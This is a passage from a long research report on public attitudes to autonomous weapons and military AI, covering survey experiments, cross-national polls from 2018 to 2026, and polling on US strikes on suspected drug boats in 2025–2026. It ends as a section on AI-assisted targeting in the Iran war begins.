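Nearly all these experiments had used American subjects, and the enemy had usually been a terrorist group. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues on the Prague team worked with Anja Dahlmann to try to address both problems in *Mind over Metal*. They ran a preregistered experiment, whose plan they had filed before collecting the data, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about the risk of misidentifying targets, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

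According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from the Peace Research Center Prague, people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. The second result weakens the suspicion that scenarios about terrorists had inflated American support. Germans and Brazilians have very different armed forces and histories, and in the 2020 Ipsos poll both were more opposed to the weapons than Americans were. If they still respond to accuracy in the same way, a substantial part of the opposition in those countries also depends on results, and high opposition in a poll doesn't mean the opposition is fixed.

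Support was higher in China than in the other three countries. Asian publics may start with different views, as a Japanese survey described by Biały and colleagues also suggests. Arai and Matsumoto found in 2024 that Japanese respondents cared more about sparing civilians than soldiers, but showed no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. Biały and colleagues take this as a sign that human oversight may matter less to the public than researchers had supposed. Results from one country are weak evidence for that, particularly when 93% of the Americans in the Prague control group wanted a pilot.

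### When others build them

People may care about a weapon's accuracy, but also about what happens to their country if others have the weapon and it does not. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, surveyed 2,500 Americans to see whether this kind of threat still moved opinion now that people were more familiar with AI. Respondents were much more likely to support lethal AI weapons if they supported AI in general, favoured military strength and American dominance, or thought other countries were competing with theirs. In an experiment within the survey, telling people that rivals or allies were already developing such weapons increased support, as the Brookings and Gallup questions about foreign competitors had also done.

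The researchers conclude that concern for security can override opposition to weapons that people regard as taboo. That fits the result for rivals better than the result for allies, since an American has little reason to feel threatened by a British autonomous drone. Respondents may have taken an ally's programme as evidence that decent countries consider the weapons acceptable, or that the weapons are inevitable. If so, tolerance could rise simply because the weapons spread, even if they have not proved accurate or useful in war.

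News of foreign programmes did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want their country to build the weapons because others are building them, and still consistently want everyone to stop. This gives legislatures a reason to consider separately two proposals that opponents of the weapons often combine. Public support for giving up the weapons unilaterally will probably fall as rivals build them, but support for a treaty that also binds those rivals may hold.

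The Prague researchers are more pessimistic about regulation. They argue that limits may be unsustainable if autonomous weapons turn out to be better than people at telling civilians from combatants, because the public will then support using them. They advise campaigners to combine warnings about accidents with the moral case, since better technology could make the warnings obsolete. Their prediction assumes that voters will judge a treaty by the accuracy of the weapons it bans, but they did not ask about treaties. DiGiuseppe and colleagues did ask about them, and support for limits did not change when the argument for building the weapons got stronger. However, that argument was about foreign competition, not accuracy.

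### From one scenario to years of news

Respondents in these experiments read a risk figure that the researchers present as data from previous operations, and no one disputes it. In a war, the figure would come from an army or a manufacturer with an interest in it. In Kreps's drone experiments, a critic's allegation moved opinion far less than a claim stated as fact, and the Joint Chiefs' assurances hardly moved it. A defence ministry that announced its autonomous drones were more accurate than its pilots would probably move opinion by far less than 48 points.

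The scenarios in experiments on autonomous weapons give error rates, while news reports describe individual incidents. If piloted drones hit the wrong target in 100 of 1,000 strikes and autonomous drones in 50, the autonomous drones err half as often, but the public sees up to 50 stories about a machine that killed the wrong people. Psychologists have found that people are much less forgiving of a machine's mistakes than of a person's, and lose confidence in an algorithm after watching it err, even when it does better than the human alternative. Accurate autonomous weapons could therefore lose support as they are used more, unless someone keeps publishing how their error rates compare with those of piloted weapons. The experiments cannot detect this, because their respondents never see the weapon fail.

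It is also unclear how long a scenario's effect lasts. The Prague researchers followed up with participants a month after the experiment, but they used the follow-up for the questions about dignity and did not ask about the two drones again. Nobody has followed the same people for years to see whether those who oppose the weapons on principle in one survey still do so in the next. They might get used to the weapons, find new reasons for the same opposition, or start thinking about outcomes because the news reports so many of them. Any of these would change the proportions of Horowitz and Maxey's four groups, on which all the predictions about exposure depend.

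*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), a study design registered in May 2026 for about 1,500 Americans, may provide a more precise measure of fixed opposition. Chan and Kurtis plan to ask whether people would accept an AI weapon system in place of human decision-makers if it performed 1% better, then 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and up to 100% for those who keep refusing. They will ask the same about protection of civilians and cost. Anyone who refuses every improvement on every measure counts as a "never-switcher". Respondents can also give up part of a small bonus to change a real $100 donation to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which tests whether they will pay to act on their principles. Half of those who judge weapons will read about a fully autonomous system and half about one with human oversight.

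Repeating the study every few years could show whether principled opposition survives exposure. But with 375 people reading about the fully autonomous system each time, the share of people who never switch would have to change by about seven percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

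## Whether familiarity with AI or nearness to war raises acceptance, 2018 to 2026

Outside survey experiments, people encounter automated force and AI over many years, through the news, their own use of AI and, in some countries, a nearby war. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to such long exposure, so the evidence on its effects comes from laboratory studies of violence, repeated polls and comparisons between countries.

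### Getting used to violence

Short experiments can reduce people's responses to violence. *Repeated Exposure to Media Violence Is Associated with Diminished Response* reports brain scans of 14 volunteers who watched short clips from commercial films, some showing shootings and stabbings and others showing frightened faces or people dancing. The brain's response to the violent clips weakened with repetition. *Comfortably Numb* (2009) reports a similar effect on behaviour. People who had just played a violent video game for 20 minutes took longer to help someone hurt in a fight outside the laboratory than people who had played a non-violent game, and they rated the fight as less serious.

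According to *Desensitized gamers?*, the theory behind such studies is that repeated exposure dulls the emotional reaction to upsetting things, which can then make people less helpful and more antisocial. The studies did not test whether this dulled reaction also increases support for a government's drone strikes.

Hoffman and Kaire (2020), in an article also called *Comfortably Numb*, used material closer to the news. They showed people a series of videos about terrorism and tracked their emotions with questionnaires and biometric readings. The longer people watched, the weaker their reactions to the images became, although some videos contributed more to this than others. But a weaker reaction to an image is not a change of opinion, since a voter may stop wincing at footage of a strike and still think it as wrong as before.

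One experiment did measure moral judgement. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) texted 607 American adults news headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, during their daily lives. After 15 days, the participants rated the wrongdoings they had read about as less unethical than new ones.

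The effect is probably small. In a similar experiment with about 1,000 people, wrongdoings that participants had seen repeatedly scored 68.7 for how unethical they were, compared with 70.5 for new ones, a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. A shift that small would be hard to detect in a poll of ordinary size. The participants also read the same headline repeatedly, whereas each new strike kills different people. Repetition made the reports seem more true, which could increase condemnation of drone strikes, since Kreps's respondents reacted most strongly to civilian deaths presented as fact.

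Repetition can also make people more sensitive. UC Irvine's *Media exposure to mass violence can fuel cycle of distress* (2019) describes a three-year study in which people who had repeatedly seen coverage of events such as mass shootings and natural disasters became more responsive to news of later ones and more worried about the future. Viewers could imagine themselves as victims of those events, but few Americans can imagine being hit by a missile strike in Yemen. If that explains the difference, people far from a war should grow used to automated killing, while people under threat should not. But greater distress need not lower tolerance, because frightened people may want the weapons more.

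### Numbness to large numbers

Research on death tolls concerns a different effect, which doesn't require exposure over time. Psychologists call it psychophysical numbing, the tendency to care less about each victim as the number of victims grows. Someone who has never heard of drone strikes might react to 100 deaths hardly more than to 50. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) found that compassion may begin to decline with the second endangered life. In Mueller's equations for Korea and Vietnam, each additional casualty similarly lowered support by less than the one before.

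Social media data from the pandemic come closer to showing numbness that develops over time. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* found that emotional words became rarer on Twitter as reported cases and deaths rose, although users seemed increasingly aware of how deadly the disease was. That looks like hardening rather than fading attention. But this is a correlation over a few months, and the people posting at the end may not have been the people posting at the start.

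The contrast between one victim and many is also less certain than it first appears. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* discusses the photograph of Alan Kurdi, the three-year-old Syrian boy who drowned in September 2015. Daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold after newspapers printed the photograph. When 700 refugees drowned the following May, politicians did not show comparable compassion. Newspapers also gave those deaths much less coverage, so the public may have been uninformed rather than numb. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports that charitable appeals about one person worked no better than appeals about many. Västfjäll and colleagues themselves reversed the decline in compassion by describing several people as a single unit.

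People seem able to change their opinion of drone strikes without seeing a victim's face or name. Support fell by half when Kreps used the phrase "often caused a number of civilian casualties". People can judge a policy from a plain statement of fact, even if they may need strong emotion to donate. Numbness to images and numbers is therefore weak evidence that people will accept more automated killing.

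### Americans who knew AI, 2018 and 2020

Familiarity with AI is easier to test. In the autumn of 2018 and in 2020, Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked representative samples of 1,000 American adults the same questions about self-driving vehicles, surgery by autonomous machines, autonomous cyber defence and autonomous weapons. *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2022) reported how opinion had changed, and *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people who knew AI better were more supportive.

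The 2020 survey measured familiarity with AI on a scale from 0 to 5. Respondents earned points for using AI at home and at work, for recognising that services such as Netflix use algorithms to recommend films, and for answering two questions about AI correctly. Most scored low, and the average was 1.26. The last column of the table shows the difference in support, on a four-point scale, associated with each extra point of familiarity, after adjusting for age, sex, education, party and other traits.

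| | Supportive, 2018 | Supportive, 2020 | Change in support per point of familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 47.7% | 49.9% | +0.09 |
| Surgery | 45.3% | 38.1% | +0.10 |
| Cyber defence | 57.6% | 47.3% | +0.06 |
| Weapons | 40.7% | 31.0% | −0.01 |

People more familiar with AI were more supportive of every use except weapons. The 95% range for weapons runs from about −0.07 to +0.05, which excludes a link as strong as the one for vehicles. Horowitz and his co-authors had expected this. They argue that ordinary Americans know autonomous weapons from films and campaigns and never use one, so familiarity with other kinds of AI gives them little reason to trust it with killing.

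Horowitz and colleagues describe the rise in opposition to military uses as slight, but support for autonomous weapons fell by almost ten points, more than twice what chance would explain. The fall is weak evidence that exposure erodes tolerance, because support for autonomous surgery fell too and hardly anyone saw an autonomous weapon in use during those two years. Ipsos polled Americans about the weapons at nearly the same dates and found that opposition rose by only three points, which may be due to chance.

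Support for using autonomous weapons in missions of high importance to national security also fell less than general support for the weapons between 2018 and 2020. Respondents' average score for such missions went from 2.37 to 2.31, while general support went from 2.20 to 2.03. A government that wanted to use the weapons would presumably describe its mission as important, so the scores for important missions may be the better guide to how much resistance it would meet.

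Two components of the familiarity scale seem to have had opposite associations with support for autonomous weapons. People who used AI at home or at work were slightly more supportive, by 0.09 points per step, while each correct answer to the knowledge questions was associated with 0.14 points less support. The evidence for this split is tentative because only the first result is reported as significant in the paper's text, and only the second in its appendix. If the split is real, wider use of AI would raise tolerance among people who know little about how it works, and a better-informed public would be more cautious.

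Americans who had often used ride-sharing apps before the pandemic were more supportive of self-driving cars. The researchers had predicted this because these people were used to letting someone else drive. They were also more supportive of autonomous weapons, by 0.15 points for each step up in frequency of use. Ride-sharing is unlikely to have changed their views of weapons. More likely, people who try new services early are relaxed about new technology in general, and the same trait could explain why AI users look more tolerant.

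Military experience is another form of familiarity, but the respondents who were serving or had served, about 11% of each sample, were not clearly more supportive of autonomous weapons than the others.

All these results predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In 2020, people mostly used AI through voice assistants and recommendations, and many did not know they were using it.

### Nine countries in early 2026

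By the time Jungherr and colleagues ran their survey, AI was far more familiar. Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Two days after the survey ended, *The Washington Post* reported on AI's role in the American air campaign against Iran. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that jam enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

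Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones in every country. The autonomous system was the least accepted of the six, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89).

Jungherr and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how each attitude relates to average support for the six uses, holding the other attitudes constant. The table shows the estimated difference in support between two people who are one point apart on one attitude, which is also measured from 1 to 7.

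| Attitude | Difference in support |
|---|---|
| Believes that AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Hawkishness | +0.17 |
| Believes that AI is risky | +0.10 |
| Confidence in international rules | +0.10 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01 |
| Trust in major powers | −0.02 |

Belief in AI's benefits is by far the strongest predictor of support for military AI. Two people who differ by two points on it, but are alike in every other measured way, differ by 0.9 points in support. Principled opposition has no detectable link with support for the six uses taken together, which is plausible because someone can object to killer robots but accept software that reads satellite images.

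In an unplanned analysis of the autonomous lethal system alone, Jungherr and colleagues found that support was 0.17 points lower for each standard deviation increase in principled opposition, compared with 0.02 points for the six uses together. Belief in AI's benefits still had about four times the effect of principled opposition. They suspect that principled opposition would have mattered more if the question had described an offensive weapon instead of a "defense system".

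The wording seems to have let many people set a principle aside. Spaniards gave an average of 6.09 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, but rated the system that makes such decisions without it at 4.87 for appropriateness. The averages also leave out the roughly 12% of respondents who rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". The share choosing it ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. The people left out were more opposed to lethal autonomy on principle than those who answered, so the averages probably overstate acceptance a little.

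### Why one survey cannot show change

Jungherr and colleagues conclude that everyday experience with AI may shape opinion on military AI more than fear of killer robots does. Their survey cannot show this because it measured beliefs about AI, not experience with it. Respondents judged whether AI would help the economy, government planning, communication between parties and voters, and humanity's response to existential threats, and a person could agree with all four statements without having used a chatbot.

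Even a perfect measure of use would not show whether use came before acceptance. People who believe in AI's benefits may always have been comfortable with new technology, as the ride-sharing customers probably were.

Part of the link may arise because some people choose high numbers whatever the statement, which makes unrelated answers rise and fall together. This habit might explain why support was higher among people who thought AI risky and among those who trusted international rules, when the researchers had predicted the opposite of both results. Jungherr and colleagues suggest instead that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own country to have it before an enemy does. The survey firm removed people who gave identical answers suspiciously fast, but that check would miss a milder version of the habit. The habit could also hide some real effect of principled opposition by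 pushing a negative estimate towards zero.

If the 0.45 association were entirely causal, a half-point rise in the public's belief in AI's benefits would raise support for military AI by about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, and a half-point fall would lower it by as much. Familiarity could therefore raise or lower support, depending on whether people's experience of AI is good or bad.

Comparing the 2026 survey with older polls does not show whether acceptance has risen. In 2020, 55% of Americans told Ipsos that they opposed autonomous weapons in war, while in 2026 Americans rated the autonomous system at 4.31, slightly on the favourable side of the scale. But the 2020 question asked whether people supported or opposed weapons, and the 2026 question asked them to rate a defence system. The change in wording could account for the whole difference.

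### Publics near a war

Finland has a long border with Russia, and Taiwan faces the threat of a Chinese invasion. If danger raised acceptance of autonomous weapons, the survey by Jungherr and colleagues should show unusually high acceptance in both countries.

| Average score, 1 to 7 | Autonomous lethal system | Belief in AI's benefits | Hawkishness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.89 | 4.37 | 4.94 |
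| Germany | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.02 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.11 | 4.81 |
| United States | 4.31 | 4.55 | 4.89 |
| France | 4.42 | 4.25 | 4.80 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 4.45 | 3.72 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 4.69 | 4.27 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.24 | 5.27 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.00 | 4.30 |

Taiwan is the most accepting of the nine publics, and Finland is third from the bottom, below Spain and Italy, which are much further from Russia. Finns trusted Russia less than any other public in the survey did and were among the most willing to use force against expansionist states, but they were unenthusiastic about weapons that kill on their own.

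Belief in AI's benefits fits the ranking better. Across the nine countries, it correlates with acceptance of the autonomous system at about 0.8, while hawkishness shows no clear correlation (about −0.1). Nine countries is a small sample, and translation or local answering habits may account for part of the differences, so the averages are only roughly comparable. But about 95% of the variation in support for military AI is between people in the same country, so a country's location can explain little of it.

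In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more tended to show more support for automated lethal force. The difference was small, with people who had no trust in Russia scoring about 0.3 points higher than those who had complete trust. It was as large in Spain as in Finland, which suggests that people respond more to what they think of Russia than to how close it is.

Lillemäe, Talves and Wagner's study of Estonia, another neighbour of Russia, describes a "techno-optimistic society" in its title. Jungherr and colleagues cite it as evidence that general attitudes to AI carry over into national security, which agrees with their own result. In Japan, which has nuclear-armed neighbours but has not fought a war since 1945, the 2024 study by Arai and Matsumoto found no clear preference for remote-controlled weapons over autonomous ones. Evidence from these two countries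 cannot show how living through a war affects opinion.

Personal danger may matter more than geographic nearness to a threat. In the 2020 American survey, Horowitz and colleagues found that people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 were more supportive of autonomous surgery than others, averaging 2.51 against 2.35 on the four-point scale. They suggest that these people valued a technology that could protect patients or staff from infection. Ukrainians might value an autonomous drone that spares a relative at the front for the same reason. This is only a guess, because the comparison rests on about 160 bereaved respondents and concerns a technology meant to heal people, not kill them.

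War may not affect everyone the same way. *Consequences of Exposure to War Violence* treats aggression and post-traumatic stress as separate risks for people who have lived through war. The researchers showed participants a four-minute beating from the film *Casino*, measured the rise in their skin conductance, and asked how they felt. A similar test with footage of drone strikes could show whether people near the front have become numb to such violence. It would still need a question about policy, for the same reason that the laboratory studies of violent films do.

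The largest gap in the evidence is in the countries where automated force is most familiar. Neither the nine-country survey nor the Prague team's experiments covered Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea or Turkey. Research on attitudes to AI has concentrated on a few rich or powerful countries and has seldom dealt with security. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28.3% covered the United States and only 29 dealt with security. Without comparable figures from Ukraine and Israel, nobody can say whether people who live with these weapons accept them more than people who only read about them.

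The Israeli study *The Hostile Suffering Effect* (Nagar and Maoz, 2017) used a poll of 671 people to examine how exposure to media coverage of an opponent's suffering relates to moral concern for that opponent in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The study is about sympathy, not weapons, but it is relevant to how exposure works in a country at war. If people regard reports of enemy deaths as propaganda, more reports need not make them more concerned, and a flat reaction could come from disbelief instead of habituation.

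A poll in Ukraine would also be hard to interpret. High support could come from Ukrainians' defense against an invader, their reliance on drones to fight, or their having seen more drones than almost anyone else. Comparing towns near the front with towns far from it in the same month would help, as it did in the studies of American war deaths by locality. But the survey would miss many of the people with the worst experiences of drones, because they have fled the towns near the front or died there.

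## The US strikes on suspected drug boats, 2025 and 2026

Pollsters were slow to ask Americans about drone strikes but much faster to ask about the next US campaign of killing from a distance. On 2 September 2025 US forces destroyed a boat from Venezuela that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs, and within a week Rasmussen Reports was interviewing voters about it. The campaign was still going in December 2026. It puts few Americans at risk and, unlike the CIA's drone programme, was never secret.

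### More than 70 strikes

The Coast Guard used to stop suspected smuggling boats, and prosecutors took the crews to court. Reuters' *Just 29% of Americans support US military killing drug suspects* calls the strikes a sharp break with that practice and notes that President Donald Trump and the Pentagon often promoted them with online videos of the explosions. The White House says the country is at war with the cartels and does not need the courts, although government lawyers have argued that the strikes are not "hostilities". Amnesty International and other human rights groups call the strikes extrajudicial killings.

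By mid-November 2025 the military had carried out at least 20 strikes and killed at least 79 people. By 2 January 2026 the government had disclosed 35 strikes and at least 114 deaths, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), which opposes the campaign. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* (2026) put the total at more than 70 strikes and at least 240 deaths by late October 2026. The average fell from nearly 30 deaths a month before 2 January to about 13 a month after it.

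The strikes of 2026 also came at irregular intervals. Associated Press' *US strikes a vessel in the eastern Pacific, killing 2 people* (2026) described an August strike as the first in months. Another on 30 November killed six people and ended a pause of about a month. A strike on 5 December killed two more, bringing the death toll to at least 248, according to Associated Press' *US military kills two in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026).

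Reporters identified Reaper drones and crewed gunships among the aircraft involved. Both belong at the manual end of the automation scale. The military has published little about how it finds and identifies the boats, so software may do more of that work than outsiders know. The pollsters didn't ask about drones or AI. Their results show what Americans think of remote killing in which no Americans die, but are only indirect evidence of what they would think of a machine that picked out the boats.

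### From 27% to 71%

Rasmussen Reports' *Drug War* (2025) found that 62% of likely voters approved of Trump's use of the military against what the pollster called a drug-smuggling boat. In October, a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 71% of voters favoured destroying boats that bring drugs into the country. Both polls were worded as if the boats were known to carry drugs.

Later that month YouGov polled adult citizens twice, a week apart. It first asked about attacking and destroying ships in the sea around Venezuela, without mentioning drugs or deaths. In the second poll, *U.S. Military Boat Strikes* (2025), it told respondents that the strikes had "killed several dozen people that the government claims were involved in drug smuggling".

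Anderson, Shaw and Classen (2025), in *National Defense Survey*, reported the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation's annual poll, conducted at almost the same time. Its question on "using military force against suspected drug traffickers in Latin America and the Caribbean" mentioned neither boats nor deaths. The question in the November Reuters/Ipsos poll was about using the military to kill suspected traffickers without a judge or court being involved. *Nearly half of US citizens oppose airstrikes on alleged 'drug boats'* describes a second Reuters/Ipsos poll, published on 10 December, whose question also specified that no judge or court had authorised the strikes.

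| Poll, 2025 | What the question described | Approve | Disapprove | Approval among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen, 7–9 September | Military action against a drug-smuggling boat | 62% | 30% | 67% |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris, October | Destroying boats that bring in drugs | 71% | n/a | n/a |
| YouGov, 17–22 October | Destroying ships around Venezuela | 27% | 42% | 39% |
| YouGov, 24–28 October | Strikes that killed dozens of alleged smugglers | 42% | 43% | 49% |
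| Reagan Foundation, 23 October–3 November | Force against suspected traffickers | 62% | 36% | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, November | Killing suspects without a judge or court | 29% | 51% | 36% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, December | Strikes without a judge's or court's approval | 34% | 48% | 41% |

The first row can't be soundly compared with the fifth or sixth, because the questions and respondents were different. Comparing it with the sixth would suggest that support had halved in two months, and comparing it with the fifth would suggest that nothing had changed.

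### What a few words did

The two YouGov polls come closest to a controlled comparison, since the same firm drew both samples from the same panel within two weeks. Approval was 15 points higher when the question mentioned the deaths and the drugs. Disapproval was almost identical, both overall and within each party.

| | Approve, no mention of drugs or deaths | Approve, both mentioned | Disapprove, no mention | Disapprove, both mentioned |
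|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 55% | 76% | 16% | 15% |
| Independents | 21% | 34% | 42% | 44% |
| Democrats | 8% | 19% | 67% | 70% |

The extra approval came from people who would otherwise have had no opinion, whose share fell from 31% to 15%. Opponents seem to have been against the strikes however the question was worded, while many potential supporters wanted a reason, which the claim about smuggling provided. Adding "killed several dozen people" produced no more opponents, even though a sentence about civilian casualties had halved support for drone strikes in Kreps's experiment. Presumably many respondents didn't count alleged smugglers as civilians.

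However, YouGov did not assign the wordings at random, and the later questionnaire also asked people to judge nine claims about the strikes before asking whether they approved. These included the claims that fentanyl is the leading cause of overdose deaths, which 77% thought true, and that some of the boats were civilian or fishing vessels, which 43% thought true. Either could have influenced the answer that followed.

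The same respondents then read a remark by Trump that described the same policy without the legal and military vocabulary. He had said that he would probably not ask for a declaration of war and was "just going to kill people" who bring drugs into the country. Of the respondents, 35% approved, seven points fewer than had approved of the strikes, and 53% disapproved, ten points more.

Whether the question mentioned a judge made a bigger difference to support. In the weeks around the start of November, the Reagan Foundation found 62% in favour of force against suspected traffickers, while Reuters/Ipsos found 29% in favour of killing them without a judge. Part of that 33-point gap comes from the undecided. Only 2% had no opinion in the Reagan poll, which conducted 984 of its 2,507 interviews by telephone, compared with 20% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap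 is 27 points.

Much of the rest probably reflects how respondents understood the options. "Military force" can mean boarding a ship and arresting its crew. The Reuters/Ipsos wording rules that out and reminds people that suspects normally get a trial. The answers differed even among Democrats. *Polling News*, on the Republican strategist Karl Rove's website, puts their support at 36% on the Reagan question. It was 10% on the Reuters/Ipsos question.

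A YouGov poll for the ACLU, conducted on 17–19 December, used the wording least favourable to the government, describing the targets as "civilian boats" and stating that the government "has not provided any evidence to the public". A majority of voters disapproved, including 87% of Democrats and 53% of independents, compared with 70% and 44% in YouGov's late-October poll. Among Republicans, 15% disapproved in both polls. In the ACLU poll, 21% of respondents strongly approved, compared with 25% in October, a drop small enough to be chance. The hostile wording appears to have raised disapproval only among people outside the president's party, though the surveys covered slightly different populations and two months of news separated them.

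A further poll from October, described in the conservative website NewsBusters' *Two-Thirds of Americans Call Drug-Smuggling to U.S. a 'Major Problem'*, found 48% in favour of the strikes and 38% against. The article describes the strikes as "lethal" but also as meant to combat smuggling. This wording includes some of each side's argument, and the result fell in the middle of the range.

None of these questions is neutral enough to justify discarding the others. The YouGov question that left out drugs and deaths also left out the government's whole reason for the strikes, and nearly a third of respondents could not answer it. Carpenter and Horowitz had the same argument about survey questions on autonomous weapons. The best wording depends on the purpose. The Reagan wording is a fair guide to how the public responds when it hears only the government's case, and the Reuters/Ipsos wording to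 how it responds once opponents have raised the question of trials.

### Two comparisons over time

Only two pairs of polls kept their wording close enough to measure change, and each covers about a month.

YouGov asked in September and again in October about the US Navy's deployment around Venezuela. Approval fell from 36% to 30%, while disapproval barely moved, from 38% to 37%. The drop in approval is just over the roughly five points that chance could produce, so it is probably real but could be very small. Most of it came from Republicans, whose approval fell from 68% to 58%, though that change is also close to what chance could produce in a party subsample. The question was about the deployment and not the strikes, so people who feared that the ships were there to start a war with Venezuela could have turned against the deployment while still supporting the strikes.

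The two Reuters/Ipsos polls suggest the opposite. Support for killing suspects without a court rose from 29% in November to 34% in December, while opposition fell from 51% to 48%. With samples of 1,200 and 4,434 people, a change must exceed about three points to be distinguishable from sampling error, so the rise in support is significant but the fall in opposition is not. Much of the change again came from Republicans, whose opposition fell from 27% to about a fifth.

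One measure fell and the other rose, so the two pairs show neither hardening nor erosion. They show that Republicans were the group whose opinion was still changing, as the theory of elite cues predicts when a Republican president defends a new policy and some of his party's voters are unsure about it. Democratic opinion had less room to shift, since three-quarters of Democrats already opposed the killings in November.

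### The second strike on survivors

In late November, between those two Reuters/Ipsos polls, *The Washington Post* reported that the 2 September strike had left two men alive in the wreckage and that the military had then killed them in a second strike. The White House confirmed the second strike and said an admiral had ordered it.

In an Economist/YouGov poll of 5–8 December, more than twice as many Americans called the killing of survivors unjustified as called it justified (YouGov, 2025). In the ACLU poll, 47% of respondents had heard a great deal about the incident, compared with 43% for the strikes in general, 37% for the naval build-up and 36% for the seizure of a Venezuelan oil tanker.

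The ACLU also reported that 97% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 70% of Republicans wanted the government to release the full videos of the strikes. These figures overstate the demand, because the statement respondents were given also included the claim that Americans have a right to know more about their government, which few people would reject. Seven in ten respondents thought the administration had not clearly shown evidence to justify the strikes. In late October, 35% had said that the government had presented no evidence of smuggling. The increase may be partly due to the scandal, but the December questionnaire also included the claim that there was no public evidence.

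Yet support for the campaign rose on the one question that Reuters/Ipsos asked both before and after the disclosure. Support for drone strikes had stayed the same after the hostage deaths of 2015. In both cases, Americans who would condemn the particular deaths, or refuse to accept such a risk, still answered the question about the programme as before. Some may have seen the second strike as one officer's mistake. Republicans may also have rallied to an administration under criticism, which would hide any loss of support among others. Only a panel survey could have distinguished between these explanations.

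Legislators could find broad support for investigating the killing of survivors, or for publishing the videos, among voters who would not support stopping the strikes.

### Equal exposure, opposite opinions

In late October, YouGov found that 47% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters and 47% of Kamala Harris's had heard a lot about the strikes, but 78% of Trump's voters approved of them, compared with 16% of Harris's. These figures don't fit the idea that exposure by itself makes people more tolerant.

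Republicans and Democrats also disagreed about the facts. Among Republicans, 79% thought that the destroyed boats had definitely or probably been smuggling drugs, compared with 32% of Democrats. The government had publicly presented evidence of the smuggling, according to 61% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats. Of all respondents, 34% accepted Trump's claim that every boat destroyed had saved 25,000 American lives. At that rate, the first two months of strikes would have saved several times the number of people who die of overdoses in the United States in a year.

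Beliefs like these may lead people to support the strikes or serve as an excuse for supporting them. Either way, more news of the strikes is unlikely to move the two parties in the same direction, and the national average could stay flat while the gap between them widens.

Approval was also lower among people under 30, at 31%, compared with 51% among those aged 45 to 64 and 46% among those over 65. Young adults had been the least favourable to drone strikes in a 2015 poll too. Most of those young adults had since turned 30, so lower support looks more like an effect of being young than the outlook of one generation, though this rests on two polls about different campaigns.

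### Whether people stopped paying attention

Attention to the strikes had not collapsed by mid-December 2025, when the campaign had lasted more than three months and the scandal over the survivors was three weeks old. In late October, 37% of adult citizens had heard a lot about the strikes, 45% a little and 19% nothing. In mid-December, 17% of the ACLU's respondents had heard nothing. The two polls don't allow a more precise comparison, because the ACLU offered four answers instead of three and surveyed voters, who follow the news more than other people do.

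There is almost no polling on the strikes from 2026. More than half of the deaths have occurred since January, but most polls on the strikes date from the last four months of 2025. The Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), a poll of 1,254 adults in May and June, included questions on Venezuela, Cuba, Iran and drug trafficking but none on the boats. It found that 60% wanted combating drug trafficking networks to be a major focus of foreign policy. The overview of the Reagan Foundation's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), from November, covers Iran, Israel, Europe and Taiwan but does not mention the boats.

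Pollsters follow the news, so the lack of polls suggests that the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January and then the war with Iran had pushed the strikes out of the news. This is indirect evidence that public attention faded, but it doesn't show whether tolerance hardened.

The closest polling from 2026 concerns Maduro himself. Support for removing him by force appears to have risen sharply, but all but about four points of the rise could come from the change of pollster and question. YouGov found 18% in favour of overthrowing him by force in October 2025, and Reuters/Ipsos found 21% in November. The Reagan Institute's survey, taken months after US forces had seized him, found that 58% supported using force to remove him. Success may well have won people over, but the Reagan polls had found far higher support for force even before he fell. On drug traffickers, the Reagan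 figure was 33 points above that of Reuters/Ipsos within the same few weeks. On Maduro, the gap is 37 points.

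## The Iran war and AI-assisted targeting, 2026

The Iran war, which pushed the boat strikes out of the news, was the first in which the US military used AI on a large scale to select targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, that day. A ceasefire that began in April had collapsed by late July, and the war was still going on in late November. Americans read about AI-assisted targeting in coverage of the war, and pollsters asked them about the war from its first weekend.

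### What Maven did

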